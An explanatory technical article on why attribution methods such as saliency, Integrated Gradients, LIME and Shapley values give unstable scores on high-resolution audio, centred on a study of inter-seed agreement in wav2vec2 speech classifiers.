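# Why gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution methods can be unstable on high-resolution audio inputs

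## Audio inputs, attribution methods and what counts as instability

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by giving each part of the input an attribution score for how much it contributed. If a model classifies a recording as a woman's voice, for example, the scores might be highest over a few vowels. Researchers designed most of the methods in use for images, text or tabular data and later applied them to audio.

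Attribution methods fall into two broad families. A gradient-based method computes its scores from the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. A perturbation-based method replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes. On audio, the scores from both kinds often change with things that should not matter, such as the random seed used to train the model. This is called instability, and it limits the scores' usefulness. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the voice or on background hum needs to get the same answer when the analysis is repeated.

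### One recording in three forms

The most basic digital form of recorded speech is the waveform, a sequence of air-pressure measurements called samples. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples a second, as Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) do in *Explainability for Speech Models*, so a three-second recording contains 48,000 values.

A spectrogram shows how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, or frames, and measures the energy at each frequency within each frame. According to *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder* (2022), the popular setting in speech processing is a 25-millisecond window starting every 10 milliseconds. Each window holds 400 samples, and 298 windows fit into three seconds. Each window yields the energy at 201 frequencies, so the spectrogram has 298 × 201 = 59,898 values, more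 than the waveform had. Many models merge the frequencies into fewer bands on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception. With 80 bands, there are 23,840 values.

The CNN embedding exists only inside certain models, such as wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). This model passes the waveform through seven convolutional layers, which slide filters along the signal, and then through a transformer, which relates distant moments of the recording to one another. The convolutional layers turn each 400-sample window into a vector of 512 numbers. Successive windows start 320 samples (20 milliseconds) apart, so three seconds of audio give 149 vectors.

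| Form | Time steps | Values per step | Total values | Audio behind one step | Audio shared with the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 48,000 | 1 | 48,000 | one instant | none |
| Spectrogram | 298 | 201 | 59,898 | 25 ms | 15 ms |
| Spectrogram in 80 mel bands | 298 | 80 | 23,840 | 25 ms | 15 ms |
| CNN embedding | 149 | 512 | 76,288 | 25 ms | 5 ms |

Converting the waveform to embeddings cuts the number of time steps by a factor of about 320 but increases the total number of values, because each embedding vector has 512 values. Getting one score per vector means combining 512 scores, for instance by adding them.

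Neighbouring values are correlated in all three forms, for slightly different reasons. Most of the energy in speech is at frequencies far below the sampling rate. Adjacent samples of a pure tone of frequency $\nu$ have a correlation of $\cos(2\pi\nu/16{,}000)$. That is 0.997 at 200 hertz, a typical pitch for a woman's voice, and 0.95 at 800 hertz. It reaches zero at 4,000 hertz, so a hissing "s" is much less predictable from sample to sample than a vowel. Vowels also repeat. At 200 hertz, a vowel lasting a fifth of a second contains 40 nearly identical cycles, each with much the same evidence about the speaker's pitch.

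Spectrogram frames keep this regularity and gain more from overlap, because consecutive frames share 15 of their 25 milliseconds. Embedding vectors overlap far less. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a study of how to thin out the inputs of speech models, describes the audio segment behind each vector as barely longer than the spacing between vectors. Most of the remaining correlation comes from the speech itself, since many speech sounds last well over 20 milliseconds.

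An analyst can score a different representation of the audio from the one a model was built to take. For example, placing an inverse Fourier transform in front of a waveform model lets it accept a spectrogram, and the analyst can then score the spectrogram's cells. Fucci and colleagues point out that the choice of representation limits what an explanation can express. Waveform scores locate evidence only in time, whereas spectrogram scores can also separate a low pitch from a high hiss at the same moment.

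### Gradient-based methods

In any of these forms, the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class in question. The score is usually the logit, the raw number the model produces before converting it into a probability. The attribution score of $x_i$ is $\phi_i$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), presents most of the formulas below in a common notation.

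Saliency is the plain gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient score for $x_i$ measures how fast the class score changes when $x_i$ alone changes slightly. One backward pass yields all 48,000 scores for the waveform, so the method needs very little compute. Some implementations take the absolute value of each score, which changes the ranking when there are large negative gradients.

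Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value it belongs to:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this is exactly what the value $x_i$ adds to the total. A side effect is that an input value of zero always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes this for images, where a black pixel coded as 0 can never be highlighted. The waveform of a tone crosses zero twice per cycle, so the scores near those crossings are small however much the model depends on the tone.

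Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and saliency gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

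$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the score is 1. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The usual baseline for audio is silence. In a silent waveform every $x'_i$ is zero, so samples at zero crossings again get a score of zero.

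SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the saliency of many noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The score is the average gradient in a small neighbourhood of the recording. The user sets the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies $n$.

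Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer of a spectrogram classifier produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid over time $t$ and frequency $b$ that records where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds the maps up:

$$\phi_{t,b} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{t,b}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t,b}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{t,b}}$$

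$Z$ is the number of grid positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result shows roughly where the patterns that favour the class occurred. It is coarse because the last layer has far fewer positions than the input. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) gives the same reason for the blurred maps that Grad-CAM produces on machine sounds.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. If unit $i$ feeds unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$ and has the activation $a_i$, its share of the relevance is

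$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes each unit's relevance back to the units that fed it, and the relevance that reaches the input is the attribution score. Each feeding unit's share is its contribution divided by the sum of all contributions, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The share can become very large when that sum is near zero, so a common variant adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator. LRP does not differentiate the output directly, but surveys group it with gradient methods because it uses a similar backward pass. In ReLU networks without bias terms, the $\epsilon$ variant reduces to gradient times input.

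### Perturbation-based methods

Testing the 48,000 samples one at a time would take 48,000 runs of the model, so perturbation methods usually alter whole segments, which are stretches of time or blocks of time and frequency. Thirty segments of 100 milliseconds cover the example recording. Because the model needs a complete input, a masked segment has to be replaced with something else. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calls this replacement the fill. It might be silence, noise or the recording's average spectrum, and the model always responds to the fill and the remaining sound together. Below, $N$ is the set of all $m$ segments, and $x_S$ is the recording with the segments in $S$ kept and the rest filled.

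Feature ablation, also called occlusion, masks one segment at a time:

$$\phi_j = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus\{j\}})$$

The score for segment $j$ is the drop in the model's output when only that segment is removed. Scoring 30 segments takes 31 runs of the model, one on the intact recording and one with each segment removed.

LIME masks many segments at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that draws random masks, runs the model on each masked input, and fits a simple linear model to the results. A mask is a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with $z_j = 1$ if segment $j$ stays. For a linear model the fit minimises

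$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_j\Big)^2$$

usually with a limit on how many segments may have a nonzero coefficient. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the masked recording becomes less like the original. Each coefficient $\phi_j$ estimates how much the presence of segment $j$ adds to the class score in the neighbourhood of the recording. The user chooses the number of masks, the width of the neighbourhood and the limit on coefficients.

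Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the segments are the players:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}}) - f(x_S)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is how much segment $j$ adds to the model's output when the segments in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those segments precede $j$ in a random ordering, so the Shapley value is the segment's average contribution over all orderings. An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of segments. For three seconds of sound divided into 30 segments, that is $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, runs.

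Practical methods estimate Shapley values by sampling. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes the simplest, which uses a small number of random orderings of the segments. For each ordering, it starts with every segment replaced by fill, restores the segments one by one, and records how much the output changes at each step. A segment's score is its average change across the orderings. Kernel SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), fits a linear model to randomly masked inputs as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that a fit to all possible masks would return the exact Shapley values. The fill is another approximation. On tabular data, researchers usually fill missing features with values from a random set of background examples, and a different set gives different scores. Audio researchers often use silence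 instead. *TRACE* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about recordings, computes Shapley values by setting small windows of the waveform to zero until the whole waveform is silent, then restoring windows.

### Reliability and faithfulness

An attribution method is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats the measurement under similar conditions, and faithful if its scores reflect what the model relies on. A method can be reliable without being faithful, just as a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is consistent but useless. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term reliability from psychometrics, along with validity, which for attribution largely coincides with faithfulness.

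Reliability is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because it takes only two sets of scores and a way to compare them. Measuring faithfulness requires knowing what the model uses, which is what attribution is supposed to show. Sundararajan and colleagues could not separate the model's errors from the attribution method's by experiment, so they turned to mathematical axioms. A common substitute for measuring faithfulness directly is to mask the highest-scored parts of the input and see how far the output falls. García-Peguinho and colleagues object that this is circular for perturbation methods, because the test favours scores computed with the same fill that it uses.

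Shen and colleagues argue that a method must be shown to be reliable before it is worth asking whether it is valid. This holds for a single set of scores that someone intends to act on, with two qualifications. First, Shapley values estimated from random orderings are correct on average, for a given model and fill, even when two short runs give very different values, and more sampling reduces the difference. Second, if the model changed between two measurements, a faithful method should return different scores whenever the two models work differently.

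### Five kinds of instability

Authors use "stability" for several different properties. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) contrasts earlier work on small changes to the input with its own measure, which concerns the spread of scores over repeated runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish variation between runs of one method from differences between trained models and from disagreement between methods. Together, these papers cover four things that can vary, namely the input, the run, the trained model and the method. The method's settings are a fifth.

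Running the same method twice on the same model and recording, with the same settings, can give different attributions if the method uses random sampling. SmoothGrad draws new noise on each run, LIME draws new masks, and sampling-based Shapley methods draw new orderings or background examples. Saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP are deterministic once the model is fixed, as is feature ablation unless the fill is random noise. Drawing more samples reduces this instability. For Shapley values estimated from random orderings, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the typical error requires four times as many.

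Attribution scores also depend on the method's settings, and extra computation does not make two different settings agree. These settings include the baseline or fill, the length of the segments, the noise level in SmoothGrad, and whether the method explains the logit or the probability. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns each input a score of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results are correct, because each explains the difference from its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey therefore count dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, provided that the researcher reports the baseline and does not present the scores as the only possible ones. Dependence on a setting that nobody has reason to care about, such as a shift of a few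 milliseconds in the segment boundaries, is harder to justify.

Slight changes to the recording, too small for a listener to notice, can also alter the scores. The usual formal measure is the largest change in the scores over all inputs $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x$:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

This definition works well for faint added noise but can mislead when a recording is shifted in time. Delaying a recording by one millisecond makes no audible difference, yet it inverts a 500-hertz tone, because one millisecond is half the tone's cycle. The distance between the original and delayed waveforms is then as large as it could be for two tones of that loudness. The attribution scores should also shift by one millisecond, so a sample-by-sample comparison that ignores the delay would count correct behaviour as instability.

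Changing the training seed means retraining the same kind of model on the same data with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. The attribution method and the recording stay the same, but the model being explained changes. Two equally accurate models may compute different functions, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns against treating them as interchangeable just because their accuracy is similar. Inter-seed agreement (ISA), which Shen and colleagues used on speech classifiers, is the share of top-scored positions that two training runs have in common. A low value could mean that the method is erratic or that the models rely on different evidence.

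Finally, two methods can disagree about the same model and recording, and often they should, because their formulas define different quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley value divides it equally, since the output stays at zero if either input does. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Such disagreement reveals little about the model unless both methods also use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature.

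A result about one of these five kinds of instability is not evidence about another. For example, saliency gives identical scores every time it runs on the same model and recording, but its scores may still change when a little noise is added to the recording or the model is retrained with a new seed. Similarly, disagreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients does not imply that either method would give different scores if run again.

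Some experiments also mix two kinds of instability by accident. Suppose a researcher applies LIME to models from two training runs of a speech classifier and finds little overlap between the scores. LIME drew new masks for each model, so the difference includes its sampling error as well as any difference between the models. Hwang and colleagues separate the two by giving the model and the explanation method their own seeds. They vary the training seed with the method's seed fixed, then vary the method's seed on one trained model. They could not control all the randomness, because in their setup the seed had no effect on Kernel SHAP's choice of masks when it sampled only some of the possible masks. For the speech classifier, the simplest check is to run LIME twice on one of the two models. If those two sets of scores overlap no more than the scores from different models did, the low overlap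 between training runs is no evidence that the models differ.

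## The speech experiment that found low agreement between training runs

Shen and colleagues trained the same speech classifier nine times, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting versions' attribution scores for the same recordings. The versions made almost identical predictions, but their highest-scored positions usually overlapped by less than 60%, compared with 20% for random scores. Shen and colleagues published the study in May 2025 and presented it that August at Interspeech, a conference on speech processing.

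### Nine training runs of one model

The classifier was wav2vec2-base, the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, which has 12 transformer layers on top of its convolutional layers. All nine runs started from the same pretrained weights. Shen and colleagues added a small classification head and fine-tuned it and the transformer on labelled recordings. They froze the convolutional layers and the projection that passes their output to the transformer. A given recording therefore has the same CNN embedding in all nine models, and any difference between the runs arises in the transformer or the head.

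For gender and speaker identification, the researchers used 301 recordings from each of 40 speakers in Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. They trained on 80% of the 12,040 recordings and tested on the rest. For intent classification, they used Fluent Speech Commands, a set of short spoken instructions, for which the model has to choose one of 6 actions, one of 14 objects and one of 4 locations. *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025), a tutorial that uses one of the study's models, gives the example "Turn the bedroom heat down", for which the right answers are "decrease", "heat" and "bedroom". The researchers expected intent to depend mostly on particular words, and gender and speaker identity on lower-level properties of the sound.

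| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all test recordings (κ) | Agreement where at least one run erred (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Intent: location | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.591 |

Fleiss' κ measures how much several raters, here the nine models, agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 complete agreement. The low value of 0.356 for gender is based on very little data. An accuracy of 0.999 on about 2,400 test recordings means two or three errors per model, so the nine models together misclassified a few dozen recordings at most.

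Shen and colleagues report these figures to support the experiment's underlying assumption that models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different seeds rely on comparable features, especially when all of them are highly accurate. If they do, a reliable attribution method should highlight the same positions in all nine. Atanasova and colleagues had made a similar assumption in a 2020 study of text classifiers. The κ values support it only indirectly, because they compare the models' answers, and two models can reach the same answer from different parts of a recording. This may be a particular problem in the gender task. If the same 40 people appear in the training and test recordings, as speaker identification requires, a model can get the gender right either from general properties of the voice or by recognising the individual.

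### Methods, inputs and resolution

The experiment applied Saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and feature ablation to the waveform, the spectrogram and the CNN embedding, using Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. Spectrograms were scored using an inverse Fourier transform, with frames 20 milliseconds apart to match the embedding. Integrated Gradients used silence as its baseline, and LIME and feature ablation used silence to replace removed features. For the spectrogram and the embedding, a silent waveform was converted to the same form, so the embedding baseline was the embedding of silence rather than a vector of zeros.

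On the waveform, LIME and feature ablation masked 10-millisecond segments, the finest resolution that was computationally feasible. A three-second recording has 300 such segments. Saliency and Integrated Gradients score each sample separately.

The experiment then compared the scores at three resolutions: unchanged, summed within 20-millisecond frames, and averaged over each word. The Montreal Forced Aligner found the word boundaries by matching the transcript to the audio, and everything outside the words was discarded. In a separate test, LIME and feature ablation masked whole words from the start, as in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024). Masking a word measures the effect of losing all of it at once, instead of averaging many small measurements afterwards.

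It is unclear whether the Saliency results use signed or absolute gradients. Shen and colleagues write that all four methods returned positive and negative scores and that they did not process these further before aggregation, but Captum's Saliency method returns absolute values by default. The choice affects which positions rank highest, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which they used.

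### Inter-seed agreement

Let $T_i(n)$ be the set of positions in recording $n$ whose scores are in the top 20% for training run $i$. The inter-seed agreement of runs $i$ and $j$ over $N$ recordings is

$$\mathrm{ISA}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

Nine runs form 36 pairs. The authors plotted the 36 values for each combination of task, method and input type, and mainly discussed the median.

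Suppose a one-second recording has ten segments of 100 milliseconds, with these scores:

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Run B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The top 20% of segments are 3 and 4 for run A and 3 and 7 for run B. The runs share one of the two, so this recording contributes 0.5. If two other recordings contribute 1 and 0, the ISA of the pair of runs is 0.5. The cutoff can make agreement low even when the scores are similar. Here, no score differs by more than 0.1 between the runs, and the two rows have a correlation of 0.96, yet half of the top positions differ.

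Random scores give an ISA above zero on average. Let $n$ now be the number of positions in a recording and $k$ the number in the top set. If run B picks its $k$ positions at random, each has a probability of $k/n$ of being in run A's set, so the expected overlap is $k \times k/n = k^2/n$ positions. Dividing by $k$ gives an expected ISA of $k/n$, which is 0.2 when the top set is 20% of the positions. Shen and colleagues obtained their baseline by shuffling the scores, which should give about this value when there are many positions.

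Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derived the same expected overlap and proposed a corrected index, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical sets. In terms of ISA it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ISA} - 0.2}{1 - 0.2}$$

An ISA of 0.6 becomes 0.5 on this scale, and an ISA of 0.5 becomes 0.375.

### When overlap misleads

ISA compares scores position by position, so a small shift can lower it sharply. Suppose the attribution scores on a waveform rise and fall with a 200-hertz vowel, whose cycle lasts 80 samples, and the top 20% are the 16 samples around each peak. If a second model's scores have the same pattern 8 samples (half a millisecond) later, the overlap is 0.5. With a shift of 16 samples, it is zero, far below chance. Both sets of scores still highlight the same vowel, so a person reading either would draw the same conclusion. A shift matters less when the scores vary more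 slowly. If the top 20% were one unbroken stretch of 9,600 samples, a 16-sample shift would leave an overlap of 0.998.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found this problem in images. They slightly altered a photograph of a flower to change its Integrated Gradients scores, and the top 1,000 pixels before and after overlapped by only 0.14. When they counted a pixel as matched if it lay within two pixels, in each direction, of a top pixel in the other map, the overlap rose to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map they widened.

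Such a tolerance also raises the chance level. If 20% of the samples in a waveform are top positions scattered at random, the probability that a given sample has a top position within two samples of it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67. Shuffled scores would then agree at 0.67 instead of 0.2, so a tolerant version of ISA needs a baseline computed with the same tolerance.

Two positions can be equivalent even when they are far apart. In a steady vowel, one run might score the third cycle highest and another run the thirtieth, with no overlap, although the two cycles carry nearly the same evidence. Statisticians face the same problem when they choose predictors for a model. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, object that most stability measures count almost identical features as different, and they recommend a measure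 that treats highly similar features as exchangeable. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) gives an example in which two pairs of features have correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. If a procedure selected one member of each pair on its first run and the other members on its second, the two selections would have no overlap. Whether selecting exchangeable features should count as agreement depends on the purpose. An engineer checking whether a model relies on background hum only needs to know what kind of evidence it uses, but someone who wants to cut out the decisive moment needs to know where it is.

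The fixed 20% cutoff can also understate agreement when the evidence is very short. Suppose the decisive word in a command takes up 8% of the recording and both runs give all of it their highest scores. The remaining 12% of each top set comes from positions that hardly matter. If those are effectively random, each has a probability of 12/92 of being in the other run's set, and the ISA is $(8 + 12 \times 12/92)/20$, or 0.48, even though the runs agree completely about the word.

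Overlap can also overstate how much the runs agree. If half of a recording is silent and all the top scores fall in the other half, independent choices within that half overlap by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This matters most for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, because that difference is the same in all nine runs. With a silent baseline, quiet samples score near zero whatever the model has learned. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the recording's loudness, and shuffling the finished scores doesn't account for this because it destroys the loudness pattern. A fairer comparison would shuffle only the averaged gradients and then multiply them by the input difference.

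Researchers still widely use measures of this kind. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists both top-k overlap, which counts how many of the $k$ highest-scoring positions two attributions share, and rank correlations, which compare the order of all the scores. Rank correlations avoid the sharp cutoff but still compare scores position by position, so a shift can lower them too.

### Agreement at high resolution

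Without summing, most combinations of method and input type had an ISA below 0.6. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, but Shen and colleagues report that its ISA did not exceed 0.5 for most tasks. The choice of method generally affected ISA more than the choice of input.

The main exception was gender identification with Integrated Gradients on the CNN embedding, which had a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. Each plotted value is an average over many recordings, so the spread comes mainly from some pairs of models agreeing much more than others. The 36 pairs are not independent. Each model belongs to eight of them, so one or two unusual training runs could account for much of the spread.

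LIME was barely above chance in most cases, and the paper concludes that it is unsuitable at high time resolution. This result is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the number of random masks used. Captum's default is 25, although the help text in the same file gives 50. Each mask keeps or removes every segment with equal probability. Captum then fits a Lasso regression, a linear model with a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

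With 25 masks, a Lasso fit generally has at most 25 nonzero coefficients. A three-second waveform has 300 segments, so its top 20% contains 60. At least 35 of those 60 would be segments without a positive score, mostly tied at zero, and which tied segments were included would depend on the sorting routine. If the experiment used the default of 25 masks, even nine identical models with different random masks would probably produce an ISA near chance. If it used thousands of masks, the result would be much stronger evidence against LIME.

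The strength of the penalty also matters. Its default in Captum's *Lime* is 1.0 in an older version of the documentation and 0.01 in newer code. A segment present in half of the masks has a variance of 1/4, so if its presence adds $\phi$ to the output, its covariance with the output is $\phi/4$. Lasso sets the coefficient to zero when that covariance is smaller than the penalty. Even with unlimited masks, a segment would therefore need an effect larger than 4 to receive any score under the older default, compared with 0.04 under the newer one. Few 10-millisecond segments are likely to change a logit by 4.

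### Summed scores and masked words

Summing scores within frames or averaging them over words did not change the general pattern. For intent classification, no combination exceeded 0.6 even with word averages, although the task depends on words. Shen and colleagues found this surprising, because combining many scores should smooth out small variations. Their plot of this comparison covers only the CNN embedding, whose time steps were already 20 milliseconds apart, so it does not show whether summing corrects for shifts of a few samples on the waveform. But such shifts cannot explain the low agreement on the embedding.

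Masking whole words gave much higher agreement on the intent tasks, and the type of input made less difference than before. A five-word command has only one word in its top 20%, so ISA for that recording is either 0 or 1, with a chance level of 0.2. Averaging over words leaves the same five positions, but agreement there stayed low, so the smaller number of positions does not explain the improvement. The two methods differed in how they measured each word's effect.

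Location had lower agreement than action or object. The paper suggests that this may reflect how far each task can rely on redundant words. Agreement may also be lower because many commands mention no location. Of the five example commands in Shen's tutorial, four have "none" as the correct location. The evidence for that answer is the absence of a word such as "bedroom", so masking a word that is present may reveal little about it.

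For gender and speaker identification, the authors found no consistently reliable combination of method and input, with masked words or without.

### The explanation the authors propose

Shen and colleagues suggest that the likely problem at high resolution is that the gradients or perturbation effects of "such high resolution and highly correlated redundant features are very small and noisy". They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. They do not report how large the effects were, how much they varied within one model, or how much of the evidence was redundant.

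Of the four methods, only LIME involves random sampling, so the other three can disagree between seeds only because the nine trained models differ. For those three, "noisy" would have to refer to small differences between models that don't affect what the models rely on, and ISA cannot distinguish those from differences that do.

The paper argues that decisions in the intent tasks depend on specific words, so masking exactly those words changes the output and leaves little room for the models to differ. For gender and speaker identity, it suggests that models may use redundant cues spread over the whole recording. This second explanation fits poorly with the paper's starting assumption, because if many parts of a recording are sufficient to identify a speaker, different training runs may come to rely on different parts.

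## First explanation: gradients for single input values are small and noisy

Image researchers had reported small and noisy gradients for years before Shen and colleagues suspected them in speech models. The saliency map of a photograph often looks grainy, with high scores scattered over pixels far from the object. Since 2017, researchers have traced this noise to several mechanisms, including the softmax function at the end of a network and the way its layers shrink the image. If the same mechanisms operate on audio, the gradient itself may be a poor guide to which parts of the input a speech model uses. But nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it predates the transformers used in today's speech models.

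"Noisy" here means that the derivative changes sharply between neighbouring positions, or between nearly identical inputs, without a matching change in the evidence. It does not mean that the gradient is random. Small gradients become a problem when the useful part of the derivative shrinks and the erratic part does not. Smallness alone is harmless because inter-seed agreement (ISA) depends only on the ranking of the scores, and dividing every score in a recording by 1,000 does not change that ranking.

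### Saturation

A classifier turns its logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Differentiating the probability of class $c$ with respect to one input value gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The probabilities $p_k$ of the other classes add up to $1 - p_c$, so the expression approaches zero as the model becomes confident. With two classes, it equals $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 when $p_c$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p_c$ is 0.999.

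With two classes, the factor is the same for every input value and does not affect the ranking, but with more classes it can. In the speaker identification task, the model chooses among 40 speakers. Two models might both give the right speaker a probability of 0.999, while one gives most of the remainder to speaker 7 and the other to speaker 12. The gradient of the probability then contrasts the right speaker with a different speaker in each model, so it may highlight different sounds.

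Rounding adds another error when the model is very confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_c$ rounds to exactly 1 once the logit for class $c$ exceeds the others by about 17. A standard backward pass then loses the term for class $c$, so the attribution scores reflect only the other classes' logits.

Many researchers avoid both problems by differentiating the logit $z_c$, including Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. However, adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a model's logits all rise by the same amount with loudness, the gradient of $z_c$ will highlight loud samples even though loudness has no influence on the decision. Differentiating the difference between two logits avoids this problem.

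Saturation can also happen inside the network, where choosing a different output to explain does not avoid it. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a feature with a strong overall effect but a small local derivative, like the function in Sundararajan and colleagues' example that rises and then stays flat. This can happen in any attention layer of a transformer, because each layer uses a softmax to decide how much weight every time step receives. When one step has nearly all the weight, small changes to the input barely alter the weights, and little gradient flows through them. The model may depend heavily on attending to that step, yet the inputs that caused it to do so score close to zero.

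### The number of input values

Gradients for single values also shrink as the number of input values grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derived the rate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), while studying why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. For example, a single neuron might add up $d$ input values, each multiplied by a weight. Programmers usually start training with random weights whose variance is proportional to $1/d$, because larger weights would make the sum grow with $d$. The gradient for each value is its weight, so the gradient's typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

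Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rate holds for the logits of deep ReLU networks at the start of training, including convolutional networks with strides. For a waveform of 48,000 samples, the gradient for a single sample is typically about 1/219 of the length of the whole gradient vector. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so it does not cover transformers.

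To test whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The largest images had 64 times as many values as the originals but contained no new information. Accuracy did not depend on the size. The sum of the absolute gradients of the training loss grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For the largest images, the sum was about 8 times as large, so the average absolute gradient per value fell to about one eighth.

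A network that averaged the 64 copies of each pixel would give each copy 1/64 of the original gradient, so 1/8 is larger than expected. A likely reason is that the copies' gradients have mixed signs, since 64 gradients of size 1/8 with random signs add up to roughly 1, the gradient of the original pixel. Each copy's gradient would then mostly measure the effect of changing that copy while the other 63 stay fixed. No training image contained such a change, so training would have done little to correct the network's response to it.

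For audio, the best argument for attributing the instability to the gradient is probably that a single sample's gradient measures the effect of changing that sample alone. Adjacent samples of a vowel are so closely correlated that one hardly ever changes without its neighbours. If training leaves the model's response to such isolated changes largely arbitrary, single-sample scores will be small and erratic even when the model responds sensibly to whole vowels.

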